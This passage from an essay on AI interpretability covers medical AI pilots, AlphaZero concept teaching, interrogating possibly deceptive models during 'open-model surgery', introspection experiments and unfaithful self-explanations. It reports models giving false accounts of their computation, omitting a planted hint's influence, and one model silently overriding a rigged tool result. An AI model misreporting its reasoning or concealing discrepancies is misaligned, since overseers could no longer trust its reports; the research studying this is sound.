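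A trial was one of the aims of the 1990s project, and the neural networks were strong candidates for it. The researchers kept them out because they thought it too risky to let patients' care depend on a model whose other mistakes they couldn't see. This seems right to me only in that a model should be read before it is tried on patients, as drugs are tested in the laboratory before trials. Reading the model doesn't make the trial unnecessary. A physician could spot the asthma rule quickly without endangering anyone, but physicians who read the reasoning behind the CAST drugs found it convincing.

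The researchers also could not have avoided the danger by letting the model make predictions in the background while physicians made the decisions. Asthma patients would still have gone to intensive care and survived, so the model's low risk estimates would have looked correct. The researchers could have found the problem only by comparing the model's *recommendations* with the physicians' decisions.

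### AI prescriptions in Utah

Regulators in Utah make this kind of comparison. In October 2026, Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
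2. For 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily.
3. After that, physicians review a sample every week.

The system can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of its recommendations in real cases. Sara Gerke, one of Babic's co-authors, has asked whether the system is a medical device that also needs federal approval.

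The stages don't require anyone to know how the system gets from a photograph to a prescription. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a tool normally has to reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before it moves to lighter monitoring. This checks results, but it isn't yet the check London wants, because it measures whether clinicians would have prescribed the same thing, not whether patients got better. It would probably have exposed the asthma rule quickly, since physicians would have objected to sending those patients home, but it wouldn't have exposed the mistake behind the CAST drugs, because physicians made that mistake too.

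Rare mistakes can also go unnoticed. If the system goes wrong with a kind of patient that makes up one in 200, there is about a 61 per cent chance that the first 100 patients will include none of that kind.

Utah already faced a version of this problem in an earlier pilot, in which a system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The pilot covered 192 drugs, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board asked for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still approving every renewal. Originally, the system could move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, even if very few were in some groups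 of drugs. Each group now needs 250 of its own. The state has also removed flecainide from the list of drugs the system may renew.

The policy office says it is less willing to test a tool when a wrong answer would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. Acne treatment is suitable for testing because a patient can usually stop using the wrong cream if a physician spots the mistake the next day, whereas an asthma patient sent home with pneumonia might have died by then.

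## AlphaZero's chess concepts and the proposal that models teach us about themselves

Physicians could spot the asthma rule because they had knowledge about asthma that the model lacked. Chess experts are in the opposite position with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. When one of its moves looks odd to a grandmaster, the grandmaster has probably missed something.

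*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human concepts in the program's neural network, although the program had learned without human games. In a later paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that grandmasters didn't know and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

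### From activations to puzzles

AlphaZero has two parts. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then plays out many continuations and compares them. The researchers assumed that the network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, so that a position has more of the concept the further its activations lie in that direction. They looked for such directions as follows:

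1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 points stronger on the Elo scale, which means it would score about 61 per cent against the other. These positions probably call for something the program learned late in its training.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and several worse lines from the same search.
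3. They recorded the network's activations at each move of each line.
4. They looked for a direction in which the preferred line always scored at least as high as the worse ones, using as few of the activations as possible.

In symbols, they looked for the list of numbers v that does the following:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … so that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every move t

Here z⁺(t) stands for the activations at move t of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) for those of a worse line. Suppose there were only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. Then v = (0, 1, 0) satisfies the inequality, because it gives the preferred line 5 and the worse line 3. As written, v = (0, 0, 0) also satisfies it, so the working version presumably requires a margin. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

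They then discarded most of the directions, first by testing whether a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero, could learn them. For each direction they found more positions, which they called *prototypes*, that satisfied the same inequalities. The student agreed with the final version of AlphaZero on fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained it on some prototypes and tested it on others. It learned faster from prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the chosen directions captured something more specific than good chess. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the directions.

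The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining direction twice, once from the activations that AlphaZero's games produce and once from those that grandmasters' games produce. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better match, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

The novelty filter compares games, which are an imperfect guide to what people know. A grandmaster may understand a plan but avoid it because it is too hard to carry out under time pressure. The researchers also mention that people play to beat a particular opponent, while AlphaZero plays for the best move.

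### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each player attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, saw AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were, and they couldn't ask AlphaZero anything. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

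| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |

(The paper gives the last gain as 6 per cent, which doesn't fit its own scores.)

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero put it two squares further along the same diagonal, let Black chase it away with a pawn, and retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The seemingly wasted move weakens Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which would lose if the pawn had not moved. The player who worked on this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

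The players' combined score rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2, and results that mixed can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The gain is still probably more than luck.

It is harder to say what the players learned. They may have noticed that the answers were often strange and started looking for strange moves. The researchers accept this possibility, though they think players at this level look for such moves anyway. They could have tested it by showing other grandmasters random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the student program. They call the study a proof of concept.

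If the players did learn the concepts, they learned something that nobody could put into words. The researchers say it isn't clear what the positions for a concept have in common for AlphaZero, and they could only link the concept to known ones such as gaining space. This is awkward for the constitution claim, because the players seem to have gained some understanding from worked examples, without any exchange.

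The case also favours looking inside first, since the researchers found the concepts in AlphaZero's activations before teaching them to anyone. But the grandmasters saw only positions and moves, which anyone could collect by watching the program play. The researchers used the activations to choose which positions to show them. No player learned from positions chosen in another way, such as all those where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so we can't tell from the study how much the grandmasters gained from the use of activations.

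### A model that acts as a teacher

Schut and her co-authors suggest that players might learn more if they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. Been Kim, who worked on the study, developed a more ambitious version of this idea in June 2025 with John Hewitt, Neel Nanda, Noah Fiedel and Oyvind Tafjord, all then at Google DeepMind. They call it *agentic interpretability*, and they define a method as agentic if it actively helps a person understand over several turns of conversation. The method does this by building and using a mental model of the person, which helps the person build a better mental model of the language model.

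The definition has three components:

- *Proactive assistance* means that the model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for the right question.
- *Multi-turn interaction* means that understanding develops over a long conversation, with room for corrections.
- A *mutual mental model* means that the model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, while the person learns how the model behaves.

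The model's picture of the person can be as simple as remembering that they said they knew nothing about gravitational waves, or it can be an explicit record of what they have and haven't understood. Without one, a model would have to guess what the person needs or explain everything at length.

Kim and her co-authors contrast agentic methods, which use the model as a teacher, with *inspective* methods, which examine its internals. Researchers using an inspective method might look for the circuit that performs a task, or test whether a concept can be read from the activations.

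Their main example builds on the AlphaZero study. They imagine a version of AlphaZero, based on a language model, that coaches a chess player. It learns that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, so it introduces a new concept, "super_chess_37", through puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky called this range the *zone of proximal development*. The player can ask questions, and the program adjusts the next puzzle to what the player got wrong, much as Ines did with Tom and the Quarto pieces.

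In another example, developers talk to a model trained on the whole history of their project, including failed experiments and old discussions. The model works out what they have overlooked and suggests what to try next.

The proposal includes a way to measure success. Let f be one of the model's concepts, such as which answers it rates as good. The person sees a new question x and answer y, guesses whether the concept applies, and gets a point if the guess equals f(x, y). For the chess player, the test would be to recognise concept 37 in new positions.

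This is a better test than asking people whether they feel they understand. But suppose a club player talks to the program for an hour and then recognises the concept in 16 of 20 new positions, up from 9. The player has learned something about how the program judges positions, but the program's account of why it judges them that way could still be false, as long as its examples were good. Medical students likewise made correct diagnoses with the help of a discredited story about bacteria eating glucose.

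### Questioning a model during surgery

The most original part of the proposal is an "open-model surgery" for models that might be lying. Kim and her co-authors imagine researchers talking to a model while they alter its internals, for example by cutting connections, strengthening some activations or feeding signals into a circuit, and asking it to explain what changed. They compare this to surgeons talking to a patient during brain surgery to find out what each area does.

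Suppose researchers think that a certain component makes a model flatter people. They strengthen it during a conversation about someone's essay, and the model starts praising the essay. When they ask why, it says that the latest paragraph is much better than the earlier ones. The researchers know that the component changed, not the paragraph. A deceptive model would have to invent a story that fits evidence it may not be able to see, and keep the story consistent as they make further changes. Kim and her co-authors compare this to questioning a suspect whose claims the police can immediately check against physical evidence. They think that even without such changes, a long conversation would give a deceptive model many chances to contradict itself.

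This does seem to make a false account harder to maintain. But an honest model could give the same answer about the paragraph. The shoppers who praised the knit of the right-hand stockings weren't lying, and the proposal acknowledges that models often don't know why they behave as they do. A contradiction shows that the explanation is unfaithful, but it is evidence of deception only if deceptive models contradict the evidence more often than honest but ignorant ones do. Nobody seems to have measured this.

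Some experiments suggest how little an honest model might know about itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to plant a concept in a model. Researchers ask the model to talk about a word, record its activations, and subtract the average for other words. They then add the difference to the model's activations during another conversation and ask whether it notices an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the Anthropic models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injected thought about 20 per cent of the time and almost never reported one when nothing had been injected.

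If researchers made 100 changes of this kind to an equally perceptive and perfectly honest model, it would fail to mention about 80 of them, so its silence would be weak evidence that it was hiding something. Training can improve detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected up to 95.5 per cent of such changes and named the concept 71.2 per cent of the time, for concepts they hadn't met in training. But noticing that someone has added the concept of bread is much easier than explaining what a circuit does.

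The surgery also depends on the researchers knowing what they changed, just as the stockings experiment depended on the interviewers knowing how they had arranged the stockings. The conversation tests the model's honesty, but the researchers judge its answers against its internals.

### What the proposal gives up

Kim and her co-authors acknowledge that agentic interpretability needs a cooperative model. They say it may be the wrong tool if a model is successfully deceiving people, and that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes uses such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They want people to catch up in understanding models now, while most are still largely cooperative.

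The method is also incomplete, because a conversation covers only what the two parties bring up, while a researcher who maps a circuit hopes to account for everything the circuit does. A person may learn a great deal about how a model judges essays but never ask about a subject on which it misleads people.

A conversation with the model leaves no fixed artefact either. A circuit diagram is the same for everyone, so researchers can share and argue about it. Kim and her co-authors suggest that the model could write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, to help people notice misunderstandings. But if the model gave a false reason in the conversation, the summary will probably repeat it.

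Finally, the person becomes part of the method, which the authors call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". The model's replies depend on what the person asks and misunderstands, so researchers can't easily repeat the procedure or change one thing at a time. Judy Zhu and colleagues make this objection in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, and add that there are too many possible conversations to test systematically and that models may introduce new errors when they describe their own limitations.

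The objection is weaker against teaching than against auditing. In the Quarto experiment, 277 people each had a different conversation and then took the same tests. Another team could repeat this with new people and compare the averages. An auditor who wants to know whether one model is safe can't average in this way. If one conversation suggests that the model is honest and another suggests it isn't, the auditor needs other evidence to decide between them.

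Nanda, who says he mostly helped with the paper's wording and framing, has commented that asking a model what it was doing is an obvious first step, which researchers sometimes skip because it seems sloppy. His team often found that careful prompting solved a problem without elaborate tools, and he would like to see a rigorous study of when such simple methods work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda described his team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it can test on current models. He gave an example in which adjusting a model's activations, a simple method that works inside the model, did better than more complex techniques.

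He also warns that models with a better understanding of human psychology may be better at deceiving people. He would hesitate to make such methods standard practice without better solutions to deception, although he expects companies to build something similar anyway. In the garage, a mechanic who knows that the driver can't tell an air valve from an ignition sensor can use that knowledge to choose an explanation the driver will understand or a lie the driver won't catch.

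### Which claim the proposal makes

The proposal that models teach us about themselves treats explanation as something reached between agents. It takes this view further than most, since the model has to keep revising its picture of the person it is explaining to.

The proposal makes the exchange between person and model essential to its *method*, which is a weaker claim than the constitution claim that there is no explanation without the exchange. It can also sound like the constitution claim, because it holds that a teacher's success depends on what the student understands, and that human understanding is valuable for its own sake. But its test compares the person's guess with f(x, y), which is a fact about the model. The person can guess wrong, and the fact would hold even if the conversation had never happened.

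The paper doesn't claim that talking to a model can replace looking inside it for high-stakes use, and it allows agentic methods to include inspective ones. It comes closer to that claim for everyday use, where its authors hope that people can learn to predict a model by talking to it, without anyone looking inside. Researchers could test this modest version of the claim.

### Tests of the parts

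Researchers have tried several parts of the proposal, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an experiment in which human learners talk with a model that keeps track of its user and researchers measure what the learners find out about the model.

Three of the researchers behind the proposal, working with Robert Geirhos, tested one part of it in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). They taught a small language model new words while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word came to mean a single-sentence answer, because the model saw it only in requests followed by such answers. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, and checked its reply by replacing the word with the description and seeing whether the model behaved the same way.

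The model's descriptions of the new words often reproduced the words' effects. For seven simple concepts, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples, and the longer descriptions closed 83 per cent. One word made the model use "like" far more often, but its description reproduced only about a third of that effect. The results still support a limited substitution claim, because the researchers could check the description of a word against the model's behaviour.

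In the same experiments, the model suggested "lack" when asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 43 sentences to 16, and the request also worked on a larger model. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym. The description is accurate in that it produces the behaviour, but hardly anyone reading it would expect a short answer.

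In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to turn a chess engine's analysis into written advice, then tested the advice on 30 students solving puzzles. They scored each student by the estimated chance of winning from the final position. Perfect play would have scored 0.72. Against the opponent's most awkward replies, students averaged 0.44 without advice, 0.51 with o3's advice and 0.53 with advice from a chess book.

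The advice was about the puzzle each student was solving, so they may have followed it without learning anything they could use elsewhere. There was also no conversation. The proposal suggests saving money by using language models in place of human learners. When o3 itself played the puzzles, it did better with its own advice than with the book's, whereas the students did better with the book's. The differences are small, but they are a reason to be careful about replacing people in these tests.

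A program called QUEEN comes closest to the imagined AlphaZero that talks. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, connected a strong chess network to a small language model, so that the language model could use the network's activations as it wrote. They then had the language model analyse the positions after its three best moves, combined these analyses into one explanation, trained the model on that explanation and repeated the process. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale.

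QUEEN's explanations are less impressive than its chess. A language model judge gave them 2.76 out of 5 for using chess ideas correctly, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which plays far worse, scored 3.61. Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might copy the chess network's move and make up a reason afterwards. They found that it chose a different move in 54 per cent of positions with several good options, which suggests that it doesn't just copy, but doesn't show that the reasons it writes are the ones behind its choice.

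QUEEN does not model the person it is explaining to. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) comes closer by training an assistant to predict how a user will reply to a draft and to revise the draft before sending it. Both the predictions and the revised answers improved with training. But the assistant was trained to give better answers, not to help anyone understand how it works.

Someone could combine these parts and test them on club players, who are much easier to recruit than world champions. The comparison group should study the same positions with AlphaZero's moves and no tutor, because that was enough for all four grandmasters to improve.

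## A language model's account of how it adds

Nobody could say whether QUEEN's written reasons were the ones behind its chess moves. For a much simpler task, researchers have compared a model's explanation with what happened inside it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9, which is how children learn to add at school. But the researchers traced the computation inside the model and found a different procedure.

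### Two ways to get 95

The model computes the sum along separate paths at the same time. One path makes a rough estimate, adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. Another path uses only the last digits, and a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

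| | Carrying | What the researchers traced |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5 |
| The rest | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | about 36 plus about 60 is about 92 |
| Combining | put the 9 in front of the 5 | find the number near 92 that ends in 5 |
| Answer | 95 | 95 |

The model's explanation is partly right, since it did combine the 6 and the 9. It is wrong about the tens, because nothing in the traced computation carries a 1 or adds 3 and 5. The researchers also traced the answer in the conversation where they had asked for the explanation and found the same features active, so the model hadn't switched to carrying there.

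Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. It learned to add through training that adjusted its weights until the answers were right, and no text described the resulting procedure. The model was in much the same position as the shoppers who praised the knit of the right-hand stockings, and nothing suggests it was misreporting on purpose.

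### How the researchers traced the sum

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. A language model has attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and other layers that process the information at each word. The artificial neurons in these processing layers often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers therefore proceeded like this:

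1. They trained a substitute for the processing layers, made of 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9.
2. They ran the substitute on the sum, kept the model's own attention patterns fixed, and added error terms to make up for whatever the substitute got wrong.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, drew the result as a graph, and removed the parts that mattered least.
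4. They worked out what each remaining feature did by plotting its activity on all 10,000 sums from 0 + 0 to 99 + 99.
5. They altered features in the original model and checked whether its answer changed as the graph predicted.

Among these features were some that respond to particular pairs of last digits, such as 6 and 9, like entries in an addition table. The model needs an intermediate step of this kind. A feature becomes active when the total of its inputs passes a threshold, and each of the two numbers contributes separately to that total. Suppose a single feature tried to detect every pair of digits that adds up to 5. Its totals would have to satisfy

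total(1, 4) + total(2, 3) = total(1, 3) + total(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both pass the threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must pass it too, and the feature will respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

The same table entries turn up in places that don't look like arithmetic. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

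Altering the original sum gave a similar result. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers not to make too much of such numbers.

The answer 98 also doesn't rule out carrying, because carrying gives 98 for 39 + 59 too. Suppressing the last digits left the rough estimate of 92 mostly intact, which is stronger evidence against carrying, since in carrying the tens depend on whether the ones add up to 10 or more. A sharper test would be to replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2. A model that carried would then answer 83, because 1 + 2 leaves nothing to carry, while a model that combined the estimate of 92 with a last digit of 3 would answer 93.

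### What the method leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. Even in these cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. They show what information attention moved between words but not why it moved that information. The error terms are needed to get the right answer, but nobody can interpret them.

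The substitute may also reach an answer in a different way from the original. On an 18-layer test model, the largest substitute predicted the same next word as the original in only half of a varied set of cases, which excluded those where the model was very confident. Adding the error terms removes this discrepancy for a given prompt, but only because they are calculated to do so. Some of the checks in step 5 are also bound to succeed because of how the researchers make the changes, so the researchers give most weight to changes in the model's actual answer.

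Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They studied three mid-sized models and concluded that the models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and add by manipulating these points with an algorithm the researchers call "Clock". The two accounts may be compatible, because a point on a helix has a height, which could encode a number's rough size, and an angle that repeats, which could encode its last digit. But the two accounts are of different models, and there is no reason to assume that every model adds in the same way.

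### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that there is a fact about which procedure a network uses, even when two procedures give the same answers. In their view, a network's internal steps already amount to an implicit explanation of its output, one that researchers can extract and understand. They reject the view that a network is like an oracle, whose predictions we can trust only because earlier ones came true.

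Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that networks can handle cases they never saw in training. To do this, a network has to learn regularities in its training data, and regularities allow a shorter description. If a network had memorised 10,000 sums one by one, the shortest description of what it had learned would be the full list. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to reuse a table of last digits, which has at most 100 entries, for every sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal description of such learned structure the model's *ur-explanation*. They accept that some ur-explanations will be dull, because networks sometimes memorise answers or rely on faulty shortcuts.

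This lets them separate two ways in which an explanation can fit a model. Let M be the model and E the procedure that the explanation describes. Over a chosen set of inputs x:

behavioural faithfulness: E(x) = M(x)

explanatory faithfulness: sᵢ(x) ≈ aᵢ(x) at every layer i

Here aᵢ is the model's activations at layer i, and sᵢ is what the explanation implies they should be. The first condition compares only outputs, while the second also compares the steps in between.

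Carrying meets the first condition for every sum the model gets right. It fails the second because it requires one step that represents "carry 1" and another that adds the tens, whereas the model has a step that represents "about 92". The procedure the researchers traced seems to meet both conditions, at least approximately.

The model's mistakes could provide some evidence of how it adds, without anyone looking inside it. Someone who forgets to carry gets an answer that is ten too low. Someone who estimates badly and then looks for the right last digit could be ten too low or ten too high. If the model made mistakes in both directions, that would count against carrying, though it wouldn't show what the model did instead. A model that never makes mistakes on these sums provides no such evidence.

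The second condition is slightly too weak. With its error terms, the researchers' substitute reproduces all of the original model's activations on a given prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it could still use a different mechanism. To rule this out, researchers have to make the same change in both and check whether they respond in the same way. An explanation should therefore match both the steps the model takes and how those steps would change if someone interfered with them.

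Wright and van Eck objected to Craver that things in the world are not right or wrong about anything, and the same objection can be made to calling activations an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Salmon and Craver's word "ontic" in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, but they also say that an explanation has to help someone understand. Brevity alone doesn't ensure this, since a compressed computer file is usually no easier to understand than the original. So their view leaves room for the communication claim, because someone still has to put the extracted procedure into a form that people can follow and that matches the network.

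They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without a conjecture they call the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*, which says that humans can understand the algorithms networks learn when the networks generalise. If the conjecture is false, there would still be a fact about how a network reached its answer, and a stated procedure could still be faithful or unfaithful to it, but we couldn't understand the faithful one. Asking the model wouldn't help, because it would have to simplify its procedure for us, and we couldn't judge what the simplification had left out. We would have to rely on testing what the model does, as London recommends for medical AI.

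The conjecture could also be true of some things and false of others. Addition is an easy case, since people understood it long before neural networks existed. What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero is a harder case, because they seem to have picked up concepts that nobody could put into words. A success rate of one prompt in four doesn't settle much, since either the networks or the researchers' tools could have caused the failures.

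### Training models to report on themselves

Since language models learned to explain by imitating people, one remedy is to train them on correct explanations of themselves. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with Meta's Llama 3.1, in the version with 8 billion parameters. They used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of answers to three kinds of question:

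- What kind of text activates this feature?
- How would the output change if someone replaced this activation with one from another prompt?
- How would the answer change if someone removed this part of the prompt?

They then trained several models to give these answers, including a copy of the model they were explaining. If a model has special access to its own workings, the copy should do better than other models. For the first kind of question, they inserted the feature directly into the explaining model, as though it were a word. The table shows how well the descriptions matched existing labels on features kept out of training, and how well descriptions of whole activations predicted the text that would produce them. Both scores are out of 100.

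| Explaining model | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of the same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion), a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion), from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Label of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Same model, without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training clearly helped with features, and the copy needed only 0.8 per cent of the training data to do as well as looking up the most similar feature. The gain on whole activations was much smaller. The copy also did better than the larger Llama and Qwen, which supports the idea of special access. But the close relative did as well as the copy, so the advantage may come from having similar representations rather than from being the same model. The larger Llama and Qwen also needed an extra layer to translate the features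 into their own format, and the larger Llama did far worse when this layer started out untrained.

Li and colleagues trained only the copy, so strictly speaking, the original model didn't explain itself. Training also changes the copy, so its explanations may no longer be true of the copy itself. The training labels came from automated methods, so a model can learn those methods' mistakes.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when a model changes during this kind of training. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "A". If it answered A with the hint and B without it, they trained it to say that removing the hint would change its answer to B. They also penalised changes in how it answered the questions themselves. Some of its answers changed anyway. On certain questions it might now answer B with or without the hint,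 so the explanations it had learned for them were out of date.

When the model's old and new behaviour called for different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its *new* behaviour 79 per cent of the time, although one would expect it to repeat what it had learned. The figure was 82 per cent when the question was whether telling a personal story in the first or third person would change the model's judgement of people's conduct, and 63 per cent when the question was whether the user's stated role affected its willingness to help. Guo and colleagues call this tendency *introspective coupling*. It disappeared when they removed the penalty for changing behaviour.

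They also looked for a connection inside the model by copying activations from one prompt into another and measuring how this affected the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This is good evidence that the explanations depended on some of the same activations as the answers. The method still worked with training explanations taken from a Llama model whose behaviour had the same correct explanation as Qwen's only 53 per cent of the time, although the share of correct explanations fell from 88 to 69 per cent.

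These explanations predict what the model would do with a different prompt. That is useful in practice, and the letter about CK's old address would have contained this kind of information. But such a prediction wouldn't have exposed the mistake about carrying. If someone asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what it would have said had the second number been 58, the correct reply would be 94, whichever procedure it used. A model can therefore pass every test of this kind and still misdescribe its steps.

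### Putting activations into words

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to translate activations directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The researchers trained both to make the rebuilt activation as close to the original as possible:

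error = average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²

This resembles a conversation between an explainer and an explainee, with an unusually strict test of understanding. By the end of training, the second copy could use the texts to recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Always guessing the average would recover 0 per cent.

The test doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a private code, in which "horse" stands for something unrelated to horses. To reduce this risk, the researchers started the training with ordinary summaries written by another model. They later found little sign of a code, since the second copy could still rebuild the activations nearly as well after they reworded the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French.

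The texts helped researchers find faulty training data in at least one case. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the texts showed that the model was representing the user as Russian long before it wrote any Russian. This made the researchers suspect the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

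In another case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The texts suggested that it had already calculated 491 before using the tool. Tracing the computation supported this, because features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question.

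The texts also contain many false statements. For a passage on Korean history, a text might name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. False claims about the passage remained about as common throughout training. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the texts for several neighbouring words. Removing a true statement generally made the activation harder to rebuild than removing a false one, but the difference was too unreliable for checking individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could catch false statements about a passage by reading it, but false statements about what the model was thinking are harder to catch.

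Sums pose a particular problem because the first copy is a complete language model and can do arithmetic. If it received an activation taken while the model was adding 36 and 59 and wrote "95", it might have read the answer from the activation or calculated it. The researchers also say that their method can't currently reveal the algorithm a model uses. At best, it could show when the model arrives at 95, but not whether it carried the 1.

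### What an omission shows

Besides including something false, an explanation may leave out a cause. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave small language models multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. The sentence made three models choose that answer more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of their explanations, and the fourth in 6.4 per cent.

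Eftekharizadeh argues that the transcripts can't show that the models had no access to the real cause when they explained themselves. The computation that produces the explanation may never use the information about the expert, or it may use it even though the explanation leaves it out. The text could be identical in both cases, so we can't tell which occurred by reading more transcripts.

This argument is about how a model produces its explanation. Behaviour can still reveal why a model gave an *answer*. In the experiment, researchers established the expert's influence without looking inside the model, by asking each question with and without the sentence. That supports a limited version of the substitution claim, but only for causes that researchers have thought of and can remove.

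Looking inside a model doesn't automatically settle the matter either. In one test, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the stage where a model chose its answer into the stage where it explained the answer. This shifted the explanation stage by 0.194 on the scale used, but activations from a run in which the expert had named a different answer shifted it by 0.189, so almost all of the effect was unrelated to what the expert had said. In another test, a direction in the activations seemed to represent which answer the expert had named, and altering it had an effect. But a direction found in the same way after scrambling the experts' answers produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect.

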